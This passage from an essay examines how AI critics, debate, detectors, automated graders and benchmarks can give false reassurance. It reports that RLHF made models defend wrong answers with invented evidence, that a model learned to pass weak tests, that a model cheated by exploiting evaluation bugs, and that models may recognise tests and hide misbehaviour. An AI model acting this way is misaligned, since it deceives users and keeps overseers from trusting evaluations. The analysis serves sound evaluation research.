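How the contractors edited is less reassuring. They commonly deleted CriticGPT's comments but added their own less often, and the edited critiques were no more complete than the originals. This would be expected if people checked the list for false alarms and not for omissions. It could also mean that CriticGPT had left little to find. The main results cannot show which explanation is right because they do not separate bugs CriticGPT caught from those it missed.

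McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem and a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, the contractor agreed that there was a serious problem in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers as having a serious problem only 6% of the time. The critic evidently directed people to faults that others had missed, but the comparison overstates its effect because the 24% applies only to answers in which it had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted a problem that was not there.

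Later studies suggest that AI reviewers still have both weaknesses. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reviews work in which AI agents dismissed most of a code scanner's false alarms but risked dismissing real vulnerabilities too. It also cites a study in which correct verdicts often came with invented or uncheckable reasons. In another study, by Alexopoulos and colleagues, misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems in commercial use.

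### Debates between models

When an AI critic misses a fault, its critique gives the reader no sign that the fault exists. Debate is meant to reduce this problem by rewarding a second model for pointing out what the first one left out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debates about stories that the judges could not read. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers. According to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Letting the judges comment between rounds made little difference.

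Khan and colleagues also tested a lone adviser, which argued for one answer with no opponent. When another model was the judge, making the debaters more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy, but making the lone adviser more persuasive lowered it. Greater persuasiveness helped the adviser more when it was defending the wrong answer. Most AI tools in use today resemble the lone adviser.

The 88% figure does not show that debate would help someone who can examine the evidence. The judges had no access to the story, so almost any information about it was useful to them, whereas a radiologist can look at the mammogram. Every debate also included a model arguing for the right answer, which nobody can guarantee when the answer is unknown. If both models overlook the same fault, the judge will not hear about it.

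Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran similar tests on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate again beat a single adviser. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. In 2026, Xu and colleagues still described the evidence for debate as limited.

### Errors that training makes more convincing

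CAD tends to miss the cancers that people also find difficult to detect. With language models, training can increase the overlap between the model's errors and the errors people miss, because rewarding a model for convincing people may make its mistakes harder for them to notice.

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF. For the questions about stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. They asked 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers without knowing which version had produced them.

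Training barely improved the answers, but people's approval of them rose by 6 or 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model. Approval of wrong answers rose much more, from 41% to 65% with the first reward model and from 47% to 70% with the second. These percentages come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase isn't due to the trained model failing on harder questions.

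After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but false arguments. In effect, their explanations gave false reassurance to people using them to judge the answers.

The results for programs were similar. Approval rose by 14 points and acceptance of wrong programs by 18. In this part, the researchers trained the model on a substitute for human approval. Because the checkers typically tested a program with two or three simple inputs, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones. Its code also became less readable.

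The models were small even for 2024, and the checkers had little time, so the size of the effect may be different for current systems or careful reviewers. The later study by Xu and colleagues is consistent with the finding, since people often adopted a newer model's wrong answers. But it did not compare a model before and after training, so it cannot confirm the cause.

If the finding holds more widely, it undermines the assumption in the break-even calculation for medical aids that a study can measure readers' ability to catch the aid's misses once for each version. A language model may become more accurate with further training while its remaining errors become harder to catch. A company that tracked only how often users approved of the answers would record this change as an improvement.

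### Detectors of AI-made media

Other tools predict whether a person or an AI system made something. In a 2022 study, Matthew Groh and colleagues asked 15,016 people online to tell real videos from deepfakes (videos that software has altered to show something that did not happen). People were about as accurate as the leading detection software but made different mistakes. Those who saw the software's prediction were more accurate than either people or the software alone, but wrong predictions often made people less accurate.

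The average result was better than for the fake hotel reviews described earlier, where people with AI help did worse than the AI alone. This is probably because people and the software make different mistakes, so a viewer who notices something odd about a face can correct a detector that missed it. But the fakes in the study are old, and newer ones may give viewers fewer clues.

A verdict of "no sign of AI" is especially hard to interpret because detectors do worse on material from generators they were not trained on. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector wrongly flags 5% of real videos and catches 95% of fakes made with familiar software, but only 50% of those made with a new generator. A viewer thinks there is an even chance that a video is fake, and the detector finds nothing. If any fake would have been made with familiar software, the chance that the video is fake falls to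 5%, but if it would have been made with the new generator, the chance falls only to about 34%. The viewer usually doesn't know which case applies, and the detector displays the same message in both.

### Language models that trust a code scanner

Some companies put a language model between a tool and the person who relies on it. For example, a code scanner examines a program without running it, and a language model then reads the scanner's notes and decides whether the program is safe. The model could catch the scanner's mistakes, but Liu and Gao found that it may accept them.

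The researchers used pairs of functions (short sections of a program), each pair showing the same function before and after programmers repaired a known vulnerability. They built a scanner that listed risky operations and the checks protecting each one, then falsified some of its notes. They added false assurances that the missing check was present in vulnerable functions, and false alarms that the new check was missing from repaired ones. A model could disprove either by reading the code. They tested eleven model versions from four companies.

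The most closely studied model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led the model to look for the check and find it. In a test on seven new models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven models.

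The DeepSeek model disputed the notes in 80% of its answers after false alarms, but in only 28% after false assurances. When asked to verify each note in a separate step, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The difference therefore came mostly from whether the model tried to verify a claim at all, although proving that a check is absent may also be somewhat harder than finding one that is there.

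This resembles the eye-tracking study of mammography, in which the AI system's misses hurt experienced readers' performance much more than its false alarms did. The causes may differ, since people save effort and get tired, while a language model may have learned in training to agree with what it is told.

The assurances were also explicit, like a "normal" label, so the study does not show what happens when a scanner's output omits a dangerous operation. Its closest comparison gave two models true notes about other parts of the function, which did not change their average accuracy. That average combines vulnerable and repaired functions, so it could hide a drop in accuracy on the vulnerable ones. A small early test gives some reason to worry. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, the model judged only five or six of 30 pairs correctly, down from ten without notes, because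 it labeled more functions safe after working through the list.

### What reduced the models' deference

Liu and Gao tried several remedies similar to those researchers have tested on people. Rewording assurances as claims to verify at first raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but the gain on new functions was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Asking the model for a verdict before showing it the notes did little against false assurances, and printing the line of code that contradicted a false note did not help.

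The most successful remedy used the separate verification step and then gave the model a list of the notes that the code contradicted. In a test on new functions, with the prediction fixed in advance, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. An Alibaba model gained half as much, and its gain was not statistically significant. Removing the contradicted notes instead worked less well, perhaps because nothing then directed the model to those operations.

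The researchers supplied the false notes instead of using a commercial scanner's, so the study does not show how often such errors occur. It does show that a company cannot assume an AI reviewer is an independent check on a tool if the reviewer reads that tool's output. Someone who sees only the reviewer's report could be worse off than someone who sees the scanner's notes, because the report may present the scanner's false assurance as the reviewer's own finding.

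### How these studies compare with medical ones

The most informative medical experiments used experienced readers, included cases that the tool got wrong, and compared performance on the same cases without the tool. Few studies of people judging AI output do all three.

| Study | Who judged | Comparison without the aid | Results for cases the aid got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Online fact-checkers | Yes, different people | Yes |
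| McAleese and colleagues | Experienced programmers | Yes | Not in the main results |
| Khan and colleagues | People who could not read the story | Yes | Not applicable, since one debater was always right |
| Wen and colleagues | Freelancers and students | No, compared two versions of a model | Yes |
| Groh and colleagues | Members of the public | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and Gao | Language models | Yes | Yes, mainly against true notes |
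| Taib and colleagues (mammography) | Breast-screening readers | Yes, the same people | Yes |

The studies that report separate results for cases where the aid was wrong mostly tested people without specialist knowledge. The one study that used experienced programmers did not report those cases separately. Results from non-experts can overstate the harm a wrong aid would do to experts' judgements, because non-experts may follow a wrong answer that an expert would reject. They can also understate it, because non-experts have fewer correct judgements to give up.

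Most of these aids also offered an answer, an argument or a verdict. The closest equivalent to the unmarked mammogram is a critique that omits a serious bug. Researchers could test its effect by collecting programs with known bugs that the critic had missed and randomly assigning each reviewer to see the critique for half of them. If reviewers found fewer bugs when they had the critique, its omissions would be the likely cause. Comparing empty critiques with those that list only minor faults would show whether a long and mostly accurate list makes the omission harder to notice. The set would also need programs without bugs, to measure how often reviewers accept bugs that the critic invented.

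Researchers running such a study can insert as many bugs as they need, an advantage over breast screening, where they have to wait for cancers. The main constraint is reviewers' time. At 50 minutes per review, matching the eye-tracking study's 140 readings per condition would take about 117 hours with the critique and another 117 without it.

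## What a passed automated evaluation does and does not show

A reviewer who uses an AI critique to check a program can still read the program. But when a company tests a model on thousands of prompts, usually nobody reads every answer. Software or another AI model grades the answers, and the people who decide whether to release or buy the model see only a summary, which may be a benchmark score (the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model completed) or a statement that a safety test found no failures. This summary can give false reassurance, as a mammogram can when detection software leaves it unmarked, but the people reading the summary don't have the model's answers to check for missed failures.

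### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 1%. The model may fail far less often, or never, but 300 trials can't show that. If people use the model a million times, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

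The bound assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of each other. A hundred answers to each of three prompts make 300 trials, but they reveal little about any other prompt. Testing many prompts only a few times each can miss failures, because a model can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran each prompt 100 times. Even at the least random setting, about 5.5% of answers were failures. A prompt with that failure rate would produce three safe answers in a row 84% of the time. Broadwater found that older models such as GPT-4o looked similar when tested up to three times per prompt, but differed substantially with more tests.

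The bound also does not hold if a company fixes the failures the test finds and reruns the same prompts until the model passes them all. The last run is then no longer a fresh sample, because the company has changed the model to pass those particular prompts.

### When the grader misses failures

If a grader catches only a share s of the failures, a trial comes out as a failure with probability s × p, and the bound becomes:

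p ≈ 3 / (s × n)

If a grader catches only 70% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean trials rises from 1% to about 1.4%, or 14,000 failures in a million uses. The company has to measure that 70%, usually by giving the grader answers that people have already judged to be failures. If the grader catches 70 out of 100, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 60%, which raises the bound to 1.7%. With a sample of only 10 failures, of which it catches 7, the catch rate could be as low as 40% and the bound 2.5%.

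Graders also raise false alarms, which matter when a test reports some failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect screening tests. In terms of failures, it is:

failure rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In one of their examples, a grader catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It would flag 16% of the answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and 40% from a model that is wrong half the time. The share of flagged answers therefore overstates the better model's error rate and understates the worse model's.

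In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe tests of their company's AI agent, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, an automated gate passed all 100 test conversations, which would put the agent's failure rate below 3% if the gate caught every failure. A person who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, so the gate's catch rate may have been zero.

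In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none of them. The developers had never connected the gate to the judge's scores, so a conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge could score only three qualities, and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart under "brand voice". Some of the notes may have been false alarms, since the researchers did not measure how often the judge was wrong. Even so, anyone who saw only the gate's result could not have known that the notes existed.

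Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true failure rate from a gate that flags nothing. This is too strong if the catch rate is known. If a gate catches 20% of failures and flags none in 100 trials, the failure rate still has an upper bound of 15%. But their gate caught none of the 23 defects, and as the catch rate approaches zero, the bound becomes too high to be useful. The study covers one company's product, and its simulated conversations included many of the situations the gate handled worst, so it can't show how common such failures are elsewhere.

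### When the scorer is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix, and the benchmark checks it with tests the model has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed to solve. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions.

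These errors lowered models' scores. If the roughly 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve, a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so most of the remaining gap to 100% would be due to the flawed problems rather than the models.

The audit also found an error in the models' favor. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, which means they had seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which account for about six points of its score. OpenAI can't tell how many of the 31 the model would have solved without having seen them.

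OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Again, most of the faults penalised models, but some tests checked too little and passed incomplete solutions. An AI-assisted review with a final human judgement found such tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, and human reviewers found them in 9.4%. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, whose author checked every task, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable.

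The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed all the sound ones. Tests that check too little could account for some of those passes. Models may also have guessed the missing requirements or known the original solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions.

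The audits were probably better at finding errors that penalised models than errors that gave them undeserved credit. The first examined only problems that a model often failed, and the second used records of failed attempts to choose which tasks to examine closely. When a test wrongly passes a bad solution, there is no failure to investigate. An auditor looking for such tests has to read solutions that passed, much as a screening programme has to reread mammograms that the software marked as normal.

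The errors that cause false reassurance depend on how people use the score. A high score reassures a company choosing a coding assistant, so errors that inflate the score mislead it. But a low score reassures a safety team checking whether a model has become dangerously capable, so tests that reject correct solutions could lead the team to underestimate the danger. OpenAI uses such benchmarks for both purposes.

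### When the result depends on what counts

Even when a test is reliable, the people running it have to decide what counts as a failure. For example, in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which used 9,000 answers per model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. Someone worried about harmful advice would judge these models differently from someone who needs a dependable product.

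The choice made a large difference when METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or breaking a task's rules to improve its score. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

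| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these choices is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and leaving it out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged, from the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of others. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have had no reason to suspect that the figure depended on how cheating was counted.

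METR took some comfort from the misbehaviour, because a company that notices cheating would probably also notice something worse. It said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret, because a well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour would both produce it. METR thinks telling them apart would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which a conventional test before release does not provide.

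### When the model recognises the test

Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) examined models' internal activity and found that the models may recognise that many prompts in existing deception evaluations are tests.

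A model's recognition that it is being tested does not by itself make a result wrong, because the model might have behaved the same way without it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' unprompted remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. The requests themselves could explain that link, since a crude request for something harmful looks like a test, and a model might refuse it whether or not it recognised the test. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers changed models' willingness to comply with harmful requests by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test. This is stronger evidence that recognition affects behaviour, although altering a model's internals may change other things too.

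*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured. For example, a company could count how often a model mentions that it is being tested, but this would miss cases where the model recognises the test without saying so.

A model's ability to recognise tests could affect the bound much more than an imperfect grader does. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the test prompts and always behaves well on those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Then only about 60 of the 300 trials provide any evidence about real use.

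| 300 trials with no reported failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a million uses, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Grader catches everything, model recognises no tests | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| Grader catches 70% | 1.4% | 14,000 |
| Model recognises 80% of the tests | 5.0% | 50,000 |
| Both | 7.1% | 71,000 |

The 80% figure is invented and the assumption about behaviour is extreme. But if the model recognises every trial of this kind, no number of clean trials can put an upper bound on its failure rate in real use. Testers would need trials that the model can't distinguish from real use, or records of real use.

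### When graders make the same mistakes

A grader's catch rate on one set of failures may not apply to another. If the grader overlooks the same kinds of errors as the model it grades, it will miss more of that model's failures than its average catch rate suggests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models make the same mistake. When 71 models answered a set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

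The researchers then used one model as the grader, comparing the other models' answers with its own. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had the same wrong answer, so it inflated the scores of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also lowered the scores of better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A grader that examines a written answer may do better than this comparison, but it can still miss an error that it would have made itself.

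Using several graders helps less than the number of votes suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. He measured how strongly their errors were correlated and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

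More capable judges do not solve this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a separate set of pairs about safety, their average accuracy was only 71%, and a majority vote did no better.

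Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones roughly doubled the number of effective judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the first set of pairs, the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges. Adding more independent judges therefore helps only if they are accurate enough. Using different kinds of software may not make judges independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specifically for grading made many of the same errors as general language models, but could not determine why.

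Shared errors also distort comparisons between systems. In some of their tests, Hossain and colleagues found that treating every vote as separate evidence made one system look significantly better in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper analysis found no significant difference.

Suppose two graders in a safety test each catch 70% of failures. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 91%, and the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean trials would be 1.1%. If the second grader also misses 80% of the failures the first one misses, together they catch only 76%, and the bound is 1.3%, barely better than with one grader. A company can measure this overlap by giving both graders the same known failures, preferably from the model it is testing, and counting how many both miss.

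### Are decision-makers too easily reassured?

These studies show that a clean result can be misleading. None of them tested the people who read the results, so they don't show that decision-makers trust a clean result more than they should.

Even a company with great expertise can trust a benchmark too much. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro before discovering that nearly a third of it was broken. METR, however, refused to rely on any of its three estimates.

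An experiment could test this directly. People who approve the purchase or release of software would each read files on several AI systems. The researchers would tell them that half the systems fail in 0.1% of uses and the other half fail in 2%, which is too risky to approve. Participants would estimate the chance that each system is a risky one, then approve it, reject it or ask for more testing.

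The researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups:

- The first group receives a description of each system but no test results.
- The second also reads on the first page that the system passed 300 safety trials with no failures. The grader's catch rate is in an appendix.
- The third receives the same file, but the first page also gives the catch rate and the resulting upper bound on the failure rate.

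For the second and third groups, the grader would catch every failure for half the systems and only 20% of failures for the rest. Because the researchers set all the numbers, each estimate has a correct answer:

| Evidence | Correct chance that the system is risky |
|---|---|
| No test | 50% |
| 300 clean trials, grader catches 20% | 24% |
| 300 clean trials, grader catches everything | 0.3% |

Participants would be over-reassured if their average estimate for the weakly tested systems were well below 24%. The first group would show whether participants tend to underestimate risk even without a test result.

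The main outcome would be how often the second and third groups approve weakly tested systems. If the fuller first page reduced approvals from 60% to 45%, the researchers would need about 170 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each participant made several decisions. They would also have to compare approvals of the well-tested systems, because a longer summary might make people more likely to reject any system.

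Real decision-makers don't know how many of the systems they consider are risky, and they face deadlines and commercial pressure that an experiment can't easily reproduce. A company could run a more realistic version by randomly varying the first page of its own internal test reports and recording how often managers ask for more testing before approving a release.
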